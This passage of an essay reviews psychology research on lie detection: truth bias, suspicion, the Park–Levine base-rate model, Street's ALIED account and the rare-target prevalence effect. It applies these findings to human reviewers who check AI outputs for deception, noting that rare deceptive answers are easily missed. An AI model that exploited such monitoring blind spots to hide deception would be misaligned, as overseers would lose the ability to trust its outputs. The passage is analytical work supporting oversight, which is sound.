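The main reason seems to be that lying produces only weak behavioural signs. Hartwig and Bond, in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), attribute low accuracy mainly to this weakness rather than to judges relying on the wrong signs. They found that people used the signs more accurately by intuition than their stated beliefs about them would suggest. They expected that increasing the behavioural differences between liars and honest people would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

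Levine's more specific explanation is that a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well enough that their manner is no guide to their honesty. This could explain the averages in the meta-analysis, where judges recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Suppose judges believe 61% of honest speakers and catch 13% of liars because those liars are hopeless. If they treat the other 87% of liars exactly like honest speakers, they will disbelieve 39% of them, and so recognise 47% of lies overall.

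The bell curves fit these averages as well as Levine's account does, but they imply that almost any lie is slightly more likely than a truth to arouse doubt. Levine's account implies that most lies are indistinguishable from truths to someone who only watches the speaker, however hard she tries.

It is also unclear how much of the truth bias comes from the judges. In signal detection theory, c measures the position of the cutoff relative to the two curves. A positive c could mean that judges are lenient, or that senders generally make a good impression whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo note that people who try to appear honest often succeed, and they leave open how much judges and senders each contribute.

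One of their suggestions is that judges excuse their own lies and extend some of this leniency to people who resemble them. Judges and senders in these experiments were often students at the same university. If this explanation is right, people should be less lenient towards a chatbot, which resembles them much less.

### What suspicion changes

If truth bias makes people miss lies, making them suspicious might help them catch more. McCornack and Levine tested this in a 1990 experiment with 107 unmarried couples, reported in *When lovers become leery*, using warnings to arouse suspicion. Both this aroused suspicion and participants' general tendency to be suspicious affected accuracy. In some conditions, arousing suspicion substantially improved people's ability to detect a partner's deception.

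McCornack and Levine had proposed that accuracy peaks at a moderate level of suspicion, because too little leaves people gullible and too much makes them see lies everywhere. Levine says he reinterpreted the results about a decade later, after Park had the idea of the veracity effect. On this later view, suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, so overall accuracy barely changes.

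In 2011 Rachel Kim and Levine compared the two explanations by inducing three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who then judged videotaped interviews in which people denied cheating. As suspicion increased, participants judged lies more accurately and truths less accurately, and the changes roughly cancelled out. These results fitted the idea of opposing effects better than the idea of an optimal level of suspicion.

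We would expect this if suspicion moves the cutoff without changing how well judges tell truths from lies. In the table above, judges can become as suspicious as they were trusting without any change in total accuracy. Levine maintains that real suspicion has a smaller effect and only narrows the gap in accuracy between truths and lies.

Other experiments are less consistent. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews several that found little or no effect of suspicion on accuracy. In one from 1994, suspicion made experts, but not novices, less accurate. In Levine, Park and McCornack's own 1999 research, suspicion improved accuracy for lies, but accuracy for truths was highest at a moderate level of suspicion, which partly supports the older idea. Stel and colleagues suggest that some studies found no effect because they did not measure accuracy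 for truths and lies separately, which would hide any opposite changes in the two.

*Examination of the role of dispositional and state suspicion in deceptive ratings* (Takiguchi, 2025) casts doubt on whether suspicion could still improve total accuracy by leading people to look for better evidence. In its experiment, 260 participants could watch up to five videos of a speaker before deciding whether he or she was lying. Half of the conditions included information that the speaker might have committed a crime. More suspicious participants gathered less information. Those with a suspicious disposition also found the speaker more deceptive, but did not necessarily answer "lie" more often.

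Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe an answer if they have seen someone question the speaker, even if the answer is identical, but their accuracy does not improve. He distinguishes such probing from strategic questioning, which draws out useful information and can make judges more accurate.

### Can distrust make judges worse than chance?

A change in threshold can reduce truth accuracy, but it cannot make lies seem more honest than truths. Stel and colleagues reported that distrust did make lies seem more honest than truths. They asked participants to watch videos of liars and honest people while either squinting, to induce distrust, or opening their eyes wide, to induce trust. In the first of two studies, 93 students watched eight videos and rated how truthful each person was.

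Squinting participants rated the honest people as more deceptive than the liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first study and 2.09 in the second. Wide-eyed participants in the first study correctly rated the liars as more deceptive, by 1.07 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues argued that distrust makes people think more deliberately and rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they smile more or avoid eye contact.

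Levine accepts that distrust makes people worse at recognising honesty, but doubts the size of the effect and the explanation for it. Most supposed signs of lying are useless rather than misleading. A judge who relies on a useless sign is guessing, so her accuracy should fall towards chance but not far below it. To do much worse than chance, she would have to rely on a sign that honest people show much more often than liars, or judge an unusual set of speakers.

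Stel and van Dijk reply that the experiments Levine cites did not induce distrust. They distinguish distrust from suspicion: a suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives, while a distrustful one expects them to be bad. All their participants knew they would be judging truthfulness, so all were somewhat suspicious, and the squinting added distrust. They also say that one of the signs was misleading, because participants took increased hand movement as evidence of lying, whereas earlier reviews had found that liars move their hands less. But only 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements, and Stel and van Dijk acknowledge that false beliefs explained only part of the effect.

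The two sides also disagree about an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues on bogus training. Levine cites it to show that teaching people the wrong signs of lying does not lower their accuracy below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as an example of below-chance accuracy.

Levine seems right to doubt the size of the effect. In Bond and DePaulo's 107 samples that used rating scales, the average difference was 0.35 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 0.47 between samples. The results for squinting participants are about 2.6 and 5.2 standard deviations below that average. The result for wide-eyed participants was also unexpected, because Stel and colleagues had predicted that trusting participants would *not* be able to tell liars from honest people.

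The small number of videos is another reason for caution. Levine argues that studies with few speakers will give widely varying results, because some speakers' manner misleads almost everyone. Stel and van Dijk say they used only non-verbal deceptions and truths, and Bond and DePaulo's judges were close to guessing when they had no sound. A few unusual speakers could easily shift such results either way. However, if both groups watched the same speakers, unusual speakers would not explain why one group did so well and the other so badly.

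It is also uncertain whether squinting makes people distrustful. Stel and colleagues based the method partly on research showing that observers associate narrowed eyes with suspicion, but the idea that narrowing one's own eyes makes a person suspicious was only speculation in that research. Their finding needs a replication with many more speakers and a more direct way of inducing distrust before it can count as an exception to the usual pattern.

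### Forced choices and rating scales

Most of the evidence for the veracity effect comes from experiments in which judges must answer "honest" or "lie". Street and Richardson's objection to forced choices applies to these experiments, because an undecided judge still has to pick one of the two answers. A rating scale lets that judge choose a point in the middle.

Some researchers have also claimed that people detect lies accurately when they can rate honesty on a scale. Earlier reviews seemed to support this claim, with average differences of 0.86 to 1.14 standard deviations between ratings of truths and lies. Bond and DePaulo found a much smaller difference of about 0.34 in their larger collection of studies. The equivalent figure for forced choices was 0.41, so if anything, scales gave a slightly smaller effect.

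Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010), in *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling*, compared the two methods in an experiment with 140 participants. They called the supposed advantage of scales "largely illusory" and attributed the remaining differences to how much the two measures vary. For example, if people rate truths half a point higher than lies on a seven-point scale, the effect size is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 2 points and 0.5 when it is 1 point, even though the gap between the average ratings is the same.

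With both methods, participants were slightly better than chance, truth-biased and more accurate on truths than on lies, so guessing by undecided judges cannot explain the whole effect. *I told you so*, a replication study that also collected both ratings and truth-or-lie verdicts, found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs of deception were slightly better at recognising truthful statements, but no better at recognising lies.

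Neither a forced choice nor a rating scale can measure passive belief. Bond and DePaulo suspect that their figure of 56% "honest" verdicts understates how readily people believe each other in daily life.

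## How accuracy depends on the share of lies

The average accuracy of 54% that Bond and DePaulo reported comes from experiments in which about half of the messages were lies. The same judges would score differently if the share of lies changed, because they recognise truths more often than lies. In 2001 Park and Levine published a model that predicts how much the score would change. Levine concludes from it that accuracy findings at one base rate of lies do not generalise to another.

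### The Park–Levine model

Suppose a judge assesses N messages, and a share b of them are lies. She is right about a share T of the (1 − b)N honest messages and a share L of the bN lies. Adding up her correct verdicts and dividing by N gives her total accuracy:

A = (1 − b)T + bL.

For example, the judge in the first section's table recognised 70% of truths and 40% of lies, so she was right about 55 of 100 messages when 50 were lies. If only ten had been lies, she would have been right about 63 of the 90 truths and four of the ten lies, or 67% overall.

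The same equation can be written as A = T − b(T − L), which is a straight line with a slope of L − T. It runs from T, when no messages are lies, to L, when all of them are. As lies become more common, accuracy falls for a truth-biased judge, rises for a lie-biased judge, and stays the same if T and L are equal.

Here are the results for a judge who recognises 67% of truths and 34% of lies:

| Share of messages that are lies (b) | Total accuracy (A) |
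|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 1% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 34% |

This judge answers "lie" to 33% of honest messages and 34% of lies, so she has almost no ability to tell them apart. Yet a researcher could report that she is much better or much worse than chance, depending on the share of lies among the messages.

Two judges who are equally accurate when half the statements are lies can also differ widely in accuracy when the share of lies changes. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave AI models source material from one of seven theories of deception and asked them to judge whether people's statements were honest. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which averaged 54.5%. But models judged 88.1% of statements honest when they used truth-default theory and 32.2% when they used the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable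 details as a sign of lying.

Suppose both sets of models were right 54.5% of the time when half the statements were lies. The formulas in the previous section then give a T of 93% and an L of 16% for truth-default theory, and a T of 37% and an L of 72% for the verifiability approach. If only 1% of the statements were lies and T and L stayed the same, total accuracy would be 92% for truth-default theory and 37% for the verifiability approach.

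### Testing the model

If researchers measure T, L and b on the same messages, the equation must hold, because it only counts the correct verdicts in two groups. If they instead use T and L from one mixture of truths and lies to predict accuracy on another, the prediction can be wrong.

Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes published a formal test of the model in 2006, using eight base rates. The model predicted average accuracy to within about 2.6 percentage points, and the base rate explained 24% of the variance in accuracy.

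Individual scores vary a lot by luck, so the second result is not as poor as it may seem beside the first. Suppose eight base rates are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, and each judge assesses eight messages with a T of 67% and an L of 34%. Predicted accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 11 points across the conditions, while luck gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 17 points around the prediction. The base rate would explain only about 30% of the variance in individual scores even if the model were exactly right.

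Park and Levine later tested the model across cultures. In *The effects of truth-lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea* (2017), Korean students watched recordings of American students who denied cheating on a task. Depending on the condition, the denials were mostly honest, evenly split or mostly deceptive. A second experiment used base rates that were further apart to clarify the results of the first. Accuracy increased with the share of honest denials, as the model predicts.

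A bigger difference in base rates makes the effect easier to see. With a T of 67% and an L of 34%, raising the share of lies from 25% to 75% should reduce accuracy by 16.5 points, half the drop from no lies to all lies.

In the Korean experiments, judges watched recordings and could not question the speaker. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the model also applies to live interaction. All three of its experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, found a linear effect of the base rate on accuracy. The average correlation was 0.61, or about 37% of the variance. The effect appeared both for people who took part in the interaction and for people who only observed it, and whether or not they already knew each other.

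### Does conversation make people sensitive to lies?

The 2014 experiments also challenged interpersonal deception theory, which Judee Burgoon developed with David Buller. The theory holds that deception in conversation differs from deception in a recorded statement because the two people respond to each other. A liar can watch how the listener reacts and adjust the story, and the listener can ask questions.

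Levine and colleagues argue that the Park–Levine model is logically incompatible with this theory. In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015), Burgoon disputed both their account of her theory and their test of it. She argued that they had misunderstood what makes deception interactive and that her theory could also explain their results. She also cited data showing that people's judgements change during an interaction as messages become more or less deceptive.

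*Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, an earlier experiment by Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), found that people were less accurate at detecting deception after a dialogue than after a monologue. Senders alternated between deceiving a friend or stranger and telling the truth. Deceivers in dialogues also spoke more fluently and were better at managing what they revealed and how they came across.

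Burgoon and her colleagues had expected this. They acknowledged that lying in real time can be demanding at first, but thought the rhythm of a conversation would help deceivers behave normally. Listeners may also help by filling gaps in a story with plausible explanations.

*The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon, 2003) compared people who talked to a sender with people who observed the conversation. Those who took part judged the sender more favourably and were less accurate at detecting deception.

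In their reply to Burgoon, *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* (2015), Park and Levine maintained that people are insensitive to whether others are lying, with or without interaction. They reanalysed Burgoon's interactive data and argued that it supported their model better than her theory.

The effect of the base rate cannot settle this part of the dispute, because a falling line is evidence of truth bias but is compatible with either good or bad discrimination. The slope of the line depends on the difference between T and L, whereas a judge is sensitive to deception if she believes lies less often than truths. A judge who recognises 90% of truths and 80% of lies is very sensitive, yet her accuracy still falls as lies become more common.

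Separate figures for truths and lies are more informative. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers each questioned about four suspects. They correctly judged 70.70% of innocent suspects and 39.67% of guilty ones, so they believed about 71% of the innocent suspects and 60% of the guilty ones. This difference of about 10 points is only slightly larger than the one in Bond and DePaulo's averages, where most judges never spoke to the sender.

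The sample is small, but Bond and DePaulo also found no significant difference in discrimination when they compared participants with observers directly. Park and Levine therefore seem right that conversation does not make people much more sensitive to lies. "Insensitive" is slightly too strong, since the interviewers did believe innocent people more often. Burgoon's group seems right that conversation makes people more lenient, which raises T and lowers L. This makes the line steeper and could explain why her participants missed more lies than observers did.

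Burgoon's objection about what counts as interaction also limits how far the 2014 result applies. In their 2001 paper, she and her colleagues noted that answers in an open-ended interview may resemble "mini-monologues". If an experiment's conversations are like this, similar results for participants and observers are weak evidence about a free exchange, in which either person can change the subject.

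The disagreement still affects which materials researchers choose. Markowitz and Levine included full interview transcripts in their 2026 study because some theories, including Burgoon's, treat deception as interactive. They expected her theory to be more useful for detecting lies when the material included both sides of a conversation and longer answers.

### A judge who believes everything

Someone who believes every message recognises all the truths and none of the lies, so her total accuracy is 1 − b. A judge who tries to tell lies from truths does better only if the lies she catches outnumber the honest messages she wrongly calls lies:

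bL > (1 − b)(1 − T), or b/(1 − b) > (1 − T)/L.

With the meta-analysis averages of 61% and 47%, the right-hand side is 0.39/0.47, or 0.83. Lies must therefore make up more than about 45% of messages before the average judge does better than someone who believes everything.

When lies are very common, the judge has the opposite problem. Someone who disbelieves everything has a total accuracy of b, and the average judge does worse than that once lies exceed about 54% of messages. She therefore beats both of these simple strategies only when the share of lies is between 45% and 54%:

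| Share of lies | Average judge | Believes everything | Disbelieves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% | 90% |

The even split between lies and truths in most experiments falls within this narrow range. If only 1% of messages were lies, a judge who caught 47% of them would have to accuse fewer than about one honest sender in 210 to be more accurate than someone who believed everything, and the average judge accuses 39% of honest senders.

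Psychologists knew about this problem long before the Park–Levine model. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, complained that studies of the tests clinicians used to assess patients almost never reported base rates. This made it hard to know whether a test led to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. For example, if 95% of a clinic's patients do not have a disorder, a clinician who diagnoses nobody is right 95% of the time.

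The difference between believing everything and looking for lies also explains an apparent conflict between the Park–Levine model and truth-default theory. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* cites truth-default theory for the prediction that accuracy will be near 100% where deception is very rare. But the model's line for the average judge never rises above 61%, even when nobody lies. The prediction is reasonable for people who believe what they hear without considering deception, since their T is close to 100% and their L close to zero. Once someone asks them to look for lies, they start making false accusations, which lowers their accuracy on mostly honest messages.

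When lies are rare, total accuracy is almost no guide to whether a judge catches them. If 1% of messages are lies and a judge recognises 67% of truths, her total accuracy is 66.3% if she misses every lie and 67.3% if she catches them all.

Total accuracy also treats a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed lie does k times as much harm as a false accusation. Judging then does less harm than believing everything if

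k > [(1 − b)/b] × [(1 − T)/L].

When 1% of messages are lies, using the average judge is better than believing every message only if missing a lie is more than about 82 times as bad as flagging an honest message. Missing a hidden safety failure in an AI system could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary review, though missing most white lies between friends could not. A judge with poor overall accuracy may therefore still be worth having, even though most of the messages she flags will be honest.

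*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report accuracy for truths, accuracy for lies and overall accuracy, along with the share of lies if truths and lies are not evenly split. Readers can then work out how accurate the same judge would be on a different mix, as long as its accuracy for truths and its accuracy for lies do not change.

### Do truth and lie accuracy stay fixed?

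The model assumes that changing the share of lies does not by itself change T or L. Suspicion lowers a judge's T and raises L, as Levine says, so the assumption would fail if judges became less suspicious after many honest messages or more suspicious after many lies. It would also fail if the lies in one mixture were easier to spot than those in another.

The published tests could show judges adjusting to the share of lies only if the judges had some way of knowing that share. An experimenter could tell them, or give them feedback after each verdict. Otherwise they have to infer it from their own impressions, which are unreliable. The average judge would answer "lie" about six times if all 16 messages were honest and seven or eight times if all 16 were lies. She could easily overlook a difference this small, even though these are the two most extreme cases.

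Even if judges adjust to the share of lies, total accuracy may also fail to show it. The following table compares three judges who cannot tell lies from truths at all. The first always answers "honest" to 60% of messages. The second adjusts slightly and answers "honest" to 65%, 60% and 55% as lies become more common. The third knows the share of lies and labels exactly that share of messages as lies, but has to guess which ones.

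| Share of lies | No adjustment | Slight adjustment | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 59% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% | 47% | 68% |

The steady decline in the published experiments is strong evidence against full adjustment, which would make accuracy rise again when most messages were lies, but much weaker evidence against slight adjustment. The first two judges both lose 12 points between the top and bottom rows and never differ by more than 3 points, which is close to the 2.6-point margin in the 2006 test. To distinguish between these two judges, researchers would need to compare T and L separately at each base rate.

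Judges might adjust to the messages they have already seen. In the 2014 experiments, some judges had previously been exposed to truths and others to lies, and Levine and colleagues found a linear effect of the base rate on accuracy in both groups. Earlier exposure therefore did not remove the effect, but it could still have shifted T and L somewhat.

Researchers can also change how many lies judges expect. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014), Street and Richardson told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful. They described this as the first test of how beliefs about the base rate affect truth bias. If so, the earlier Park–Levine experiments had varied how many lies judges heard, but had not tested the effect of how many they expected.

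Most experiments are also too short for lies to be rare. In a typical study with 16 messages per judge, a single lie makes up 6% of the messages. Someone who reviews AI outputs might read hundreds of honest answers between deceptive ones, and so have far more opportunity to stop expecting deception.

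## Whether judges adjust to how common lies are

The Park–Levine model assumes that T and L stay fixed, but this could be wrong if judges learn that lies have become rarer. How they learn this matters because feedback tends to make people miss rare targets more often, while people without feedback sometimes report something more readily as it becomes rarer.

### Truth bias as an informed guess

In his adaptive lie detector account (ALIED), Street (2015) describes truth bias as a sensible guess by someone with little evidence. He distinguishes two kinds of information. Individuating information concerns the particular statement, such as how detailed it is or whether the speaker later admits it was false. Context-general information applies to many statements, such as a belief that salespeople often lie or that a certain friend rarely does.

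According to Street, judges rely on individuating information when it separates lies from truths well, and otherwise rely more on their general expectations. Because most people are honest most of the time and lies leave few reliable signs, judges usually guess that a speaker is honest. Where judges expect lies, the same process should produce a lie bias. Street gives the example of police officers, who expect people to lie to them and tend to disbelieve what they hear.

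Bayes' rule shows how an ideal judge would combine an expectation with a clue. In odds form, it is

odds of a lie after the clue = odds of a lie before the clue × likelihood ratio.

If a judge expects 10% of messages to be lies, the odds before the clue are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how often the clue appears in lies, divided by how often it appears in honest messages. Suppose that 55% of lies and 45% of honest messages are vague. Vagueness is then a weak clue, with a ratio of about 1.2. If 50% of lies but only 1% of honest messages contradict a written record, a contradiction is a strong clue with a ratio of 50. The table shows how likely a message with each clue is to be a lie:

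| Expected share of lies | Message is vague | Message contradicts the record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 85% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 34% |

The weak clue barely changes the judge's estimate of the chance that the message is a lie. If she expected 10% of messages to be lies, the strong clue should lead her to think this one probably is, but if she expected only 1%, she should still think it is probably honest.

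Bayes' rule also makes the truth bias in experiments look surprisingly small. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis has very weak evidence. If she expected 7% of messages to be lies, as in the diary study, she would be right most often by calling practically everything honest. Even if she expected 45% to be lies, she would do best by judging 86% of truths (T) and 18% of lies (L) correctly. Real judges call only about 57% of messages honest.

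ALIED can explain this figure with a further assumption. Judges may expect many more lies in a laboratory than in daily life because the experimenter has asked them to look for lies. They may also overestimate how dishonest people are in general. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* reports research that found this tendency. Or judges may not always choose the more likely answer. Someone who thinks that 57% of speakers are honest might answer "honest" 57% of the time, although she would be right more often if she always answered "honest".

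### Telling judges what to expect

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested ALIED by controlling both the clues and participants' expectations. They told 80 participants about a trivia game whose players could have cheated and had all denied it. The players were fictional, so the researchers could set how diagnostic each clue was. Each participant learned about four behaviours: a higher voice, an expressive face, pauses in mid-sentence and frequent use of words like "I". One behaviour might go with honesty 80% of the time, and another 50% of the time, which made the second useless as a clue. Participants guessed whether each player was lying, over 40 trials per behaviour, and were told after each guess whether they were right.

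The researchers then told some participants that the game was so hard that most players must have cheated, and told the others that it was easy and most players had been honest. All participants judged another 80 players from one clue each, this time without feedback. When the clue was useless, participants who expected honesty answered "honest" 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who expected cheating. The difference shrank as the clue pointed more strongly to either honesty or cheating.

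Street and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule to these answers. It fitted best when "most players were honest" counted as an expectation of about 60% honesty, and "most players cheated" as 40%. With a useless clue, the fitted rule gives 60% and 40% "honest" answers in the two groups. With a clue that goes with honesty 80% of the time, it gives 86% and 73%. The gap falls from 20 points to 13 even though the expectation multiplies the odds by the same amount with either clue. People who always use their expectations would therefore also show a smaller gap when they have a good clue, so the smaller gap does not show that they set their expectations aside.

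In a rival model, people use only the clue or the expectation, whichever is more informative. Its typical error on the group averages was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for Bayes' rule, but the two models did equally well when the researchers fitted them to each participant separately. The experiment is good evidence that both clues and expectations influence verdicts, but it doesn't show whether a given person combines them or switches between them.

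Bayes' rule also doesn't explain how people arrive at these answers. Peebles and Street (2024), in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, closely reproduced the results with a computer simulation of memory. Given a clue, the simulation retrieves whether it went with truth or lies. When cheating is expected, cases that ended in a lie are easier to retrieve. The simulation never calculates odds, but its answers shift as ALIED predicts. Peebles and Street adjusted three settings to fit the data, so the close match shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that people use it.

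People do not always make the best use of a strong clue. In a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues, judges who knew whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were almost always right, because the incentive was a perfect clue. When they could also observe the speaker's behaviour, their accuracy dropped to just under 80%. Street acknowledges that this seems to undermine ALIED, but replies that incentives and behaviour are both individuating information, and that the theory does not cover how people choose between two such clues.

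ALIED also doesn't specify which general expectation people will use when they have several. In Serota, Levine and Boster's *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), 60% of 1,000 US adults reported telling no lies in the previous 24 hours, and 5% told almost half of all the lies. An expectation that is sensible for people in general may therefore fit a particular speaker poorly. Someone judging a chatbot's answer could similarly draw on beliefs about AI systems, that particular model or that kind of question.

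Expectations have a weaker effect when judges watch real speakers. Street and Richardson told groups of judges to expect different shares of truthful speakers, then asked for a running verdict throughout each statement. What judges were told influenced their early impressions, but every group became truth-biased as the statement went on. At the end, those who expected mostly truths showed a truth bias, but those who expected mostly lies did not show a lie bias.

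One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the trivia experiment had only a single clue, whereas a listener hears a whole story from a speaker who often makes a good impression. A fluent answer from an AI system is more like the story than the clue. A reviewer who knows that many of the answers are deceptive might start out sceptical and still come to believe each one as she reads it.

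The wording of a base rate can matter more than the number. Helm (2023), in *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, gave 340 UK adults a fictional case in which a girl accused her teacher of sexual assault. Some participants first read that 4–8% of such allegations are thought to be false, others that 92–96% are thought to be true, and a control group read neither. They then rated the honesty and accuracy of both people's testimony from 0 to 10:

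| | Girl | Teacher | Participants' own estimate of false allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 5.89 | 5.04 | 30% |
| "4–8% are false" | 5.78 | 5.87 | 8% |
| "92–96% are true" | 6.84 | 4.74 | 14% |

Both figures greatly reduced people's estimates of how common false allegations are, but only the second made them believe the girl more. It also more than doubled the odds of a guilty verdict compared with the control group. Participants who read "4–8% are false" gave the lowest estimate, yet they no longer believed the girl more than the teacher. Helm attributes the difference to people remembering the gist of a statistic, which is "some allegations are false" in one case and "most allegations are true" in the other.

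The result suggests that telling reviewers "1% of these answers are deceptive" might leave them more suspicious than telling them "99% are honest", although a mock trial with two conflicting accounts differs greatly from checking a chatbot's answers.

### Where ALIED and truth-default theory differ

In their joint paper, Levine and Street agree that people's behaviour is adaptive but disagree about why. Street argues that people adapt by using whatever information they have, while Levine argues that people do well not to look for lies, because efficient communication benefits them more than catching lies as they happen. On both views, people will mostly believe what they hear and become more suspicious after a warning.

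Street proposed a test based on the Park–Levine model. If judges expect lies and have only weak clues, their accuracy should *rise* as lies become more common. He suggested multiplying the effect of the base rate by −1 in such settings. His later experiment supports this for cases where the clues are useless. Participants who expected cheating answered "honest" 41% of the time whether or not the player had lied, so their accuracy would rise from 41% if nobody had lied (T) to 59% if everybody had (L). Among participants who expected honesty, accuracy would fall from 67% to 33%.

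Street argued that a default belief in honesty would not allow this reversal. But Levine can reply that news of widespread cheating is a trigger, which takes people out of the truth-default. His theory does not require them to remain truth-biased afterwards. The reversal therefore rules out a fixed bias towards belief, but it is consistent with a presumption of honesty that a warning can suspend.

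Evidence about mental effort has a similar weakness. Street cites experiments in which people who expected lies could judge a statement to be a lie as quickly as others judged it to be true. In another experiment, suspicious people judged a similar share of statements to be lies whether or not a second task kept their minds busy. These findings count against Gilbert's view that disbelief always takes an extra step, but Street says it is unclear whether truth-default theory makes the same prediction.

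He also reports that truth bias shrinks when judges can answer "unsure". This supports ALIED's description of people who have to give a verdict, but it does not show what people think when nobody asks them for one.

A better test would avoid mentioning honesty and observe whether people act on what they hear. For example, participants could receive directions from an adviser who has been honest 99%, 90% or 80% of the time, and could pay a small fee to check each one. If people weigh honesty continuously, as Street believes, each person should check a little more often as the adviser becomes less honest. If Levine is right, most people should not check at all until something makes them suspicious, and then check much more. The researchers would have to analyze each person separately, because the average across people who become suspicious at different times would also rise gradually.

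### Missing what is rare

Judges can also learn the base rate from experience. The best evidence that this changes their accuracy comes from research on visual search, where people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect.

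If accuracy had been fixed, as the Park–Levine model assumes for T and L, the miss rate would have stayed at 7%. So an evaluator who tests a judge on a set with many targets can greatly overestimate the share of targets the judge will find when they are rare.

People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at recognising them, want more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated these explanations by varying how common targets were. This changed the threshold for reporting a target and the time people spent before deciding that there wasn't one, but not discrimination, measured as d′.

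A reader with a higher threshold for reporting suspicion might notice a suspicious sentence in a long AI transcript and let it pass. If she instead stops reading before she reaches that sentence, encouraging her to report weaker suspicions will not help.

Some misses are hasty responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their last answer greatly reduced the misses. Haste probably does not explain why people miss more targets when they are rare in more realistic tasks. In a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, people missed considerably more guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags rather than 50%, mainly because their threshold for reporting a weapon had changed.

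A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found only 27% of these very rare items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectations may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers of AI outputs would also lack practice if they saw a certain form of deception only once in several thousand answers.

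Trained professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cites medical studies suggesting that breast cancer screening misses 20–30% of cancers, and estimates that low prevalence might explain about half of these misses. It adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, and that reminding themselves how important a rare target is does not remove it.

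### Seeing more of what has become rare

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found the opposite of the prevalence effect. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. Over the experiment, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. The same happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. If people judged lies this way, making lies rarer would raise L and lower T.

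Of these materials, the research proposals are the most like an AI system's answers, because people have to judge them using a category with unclear boundaries. Most other experiments described here used colours, shapes or hidden objects, so it is less certain that their results apply to how people review phishing emails, social media posts or AI outputs.

Bayes' rule does not predict this widening of a category. A judge who knew that blue dots had become rare should have been *less* willing to call a borderline dot blue, and a judge who had not noticed the change should have kept the same threshold.

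*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the result depends on what people can observe about their own performance. People without feedback may notice that they are answering "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback learn that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about answering "blue".

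To test this, they analysed the answers of 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without it. In each series, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop, as in the prevalence effect. Without it, they called more dots blue. In both cases, their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so the difference came from their threshold for calling a dot blue.

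A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and gave similar results. But people who had already completed the series with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the cautious threshold they had just learned.

A conference abstract by Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to visual search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. Among another 98 people who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses or search time, but it did increase false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

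### Which result applies to AI outputs

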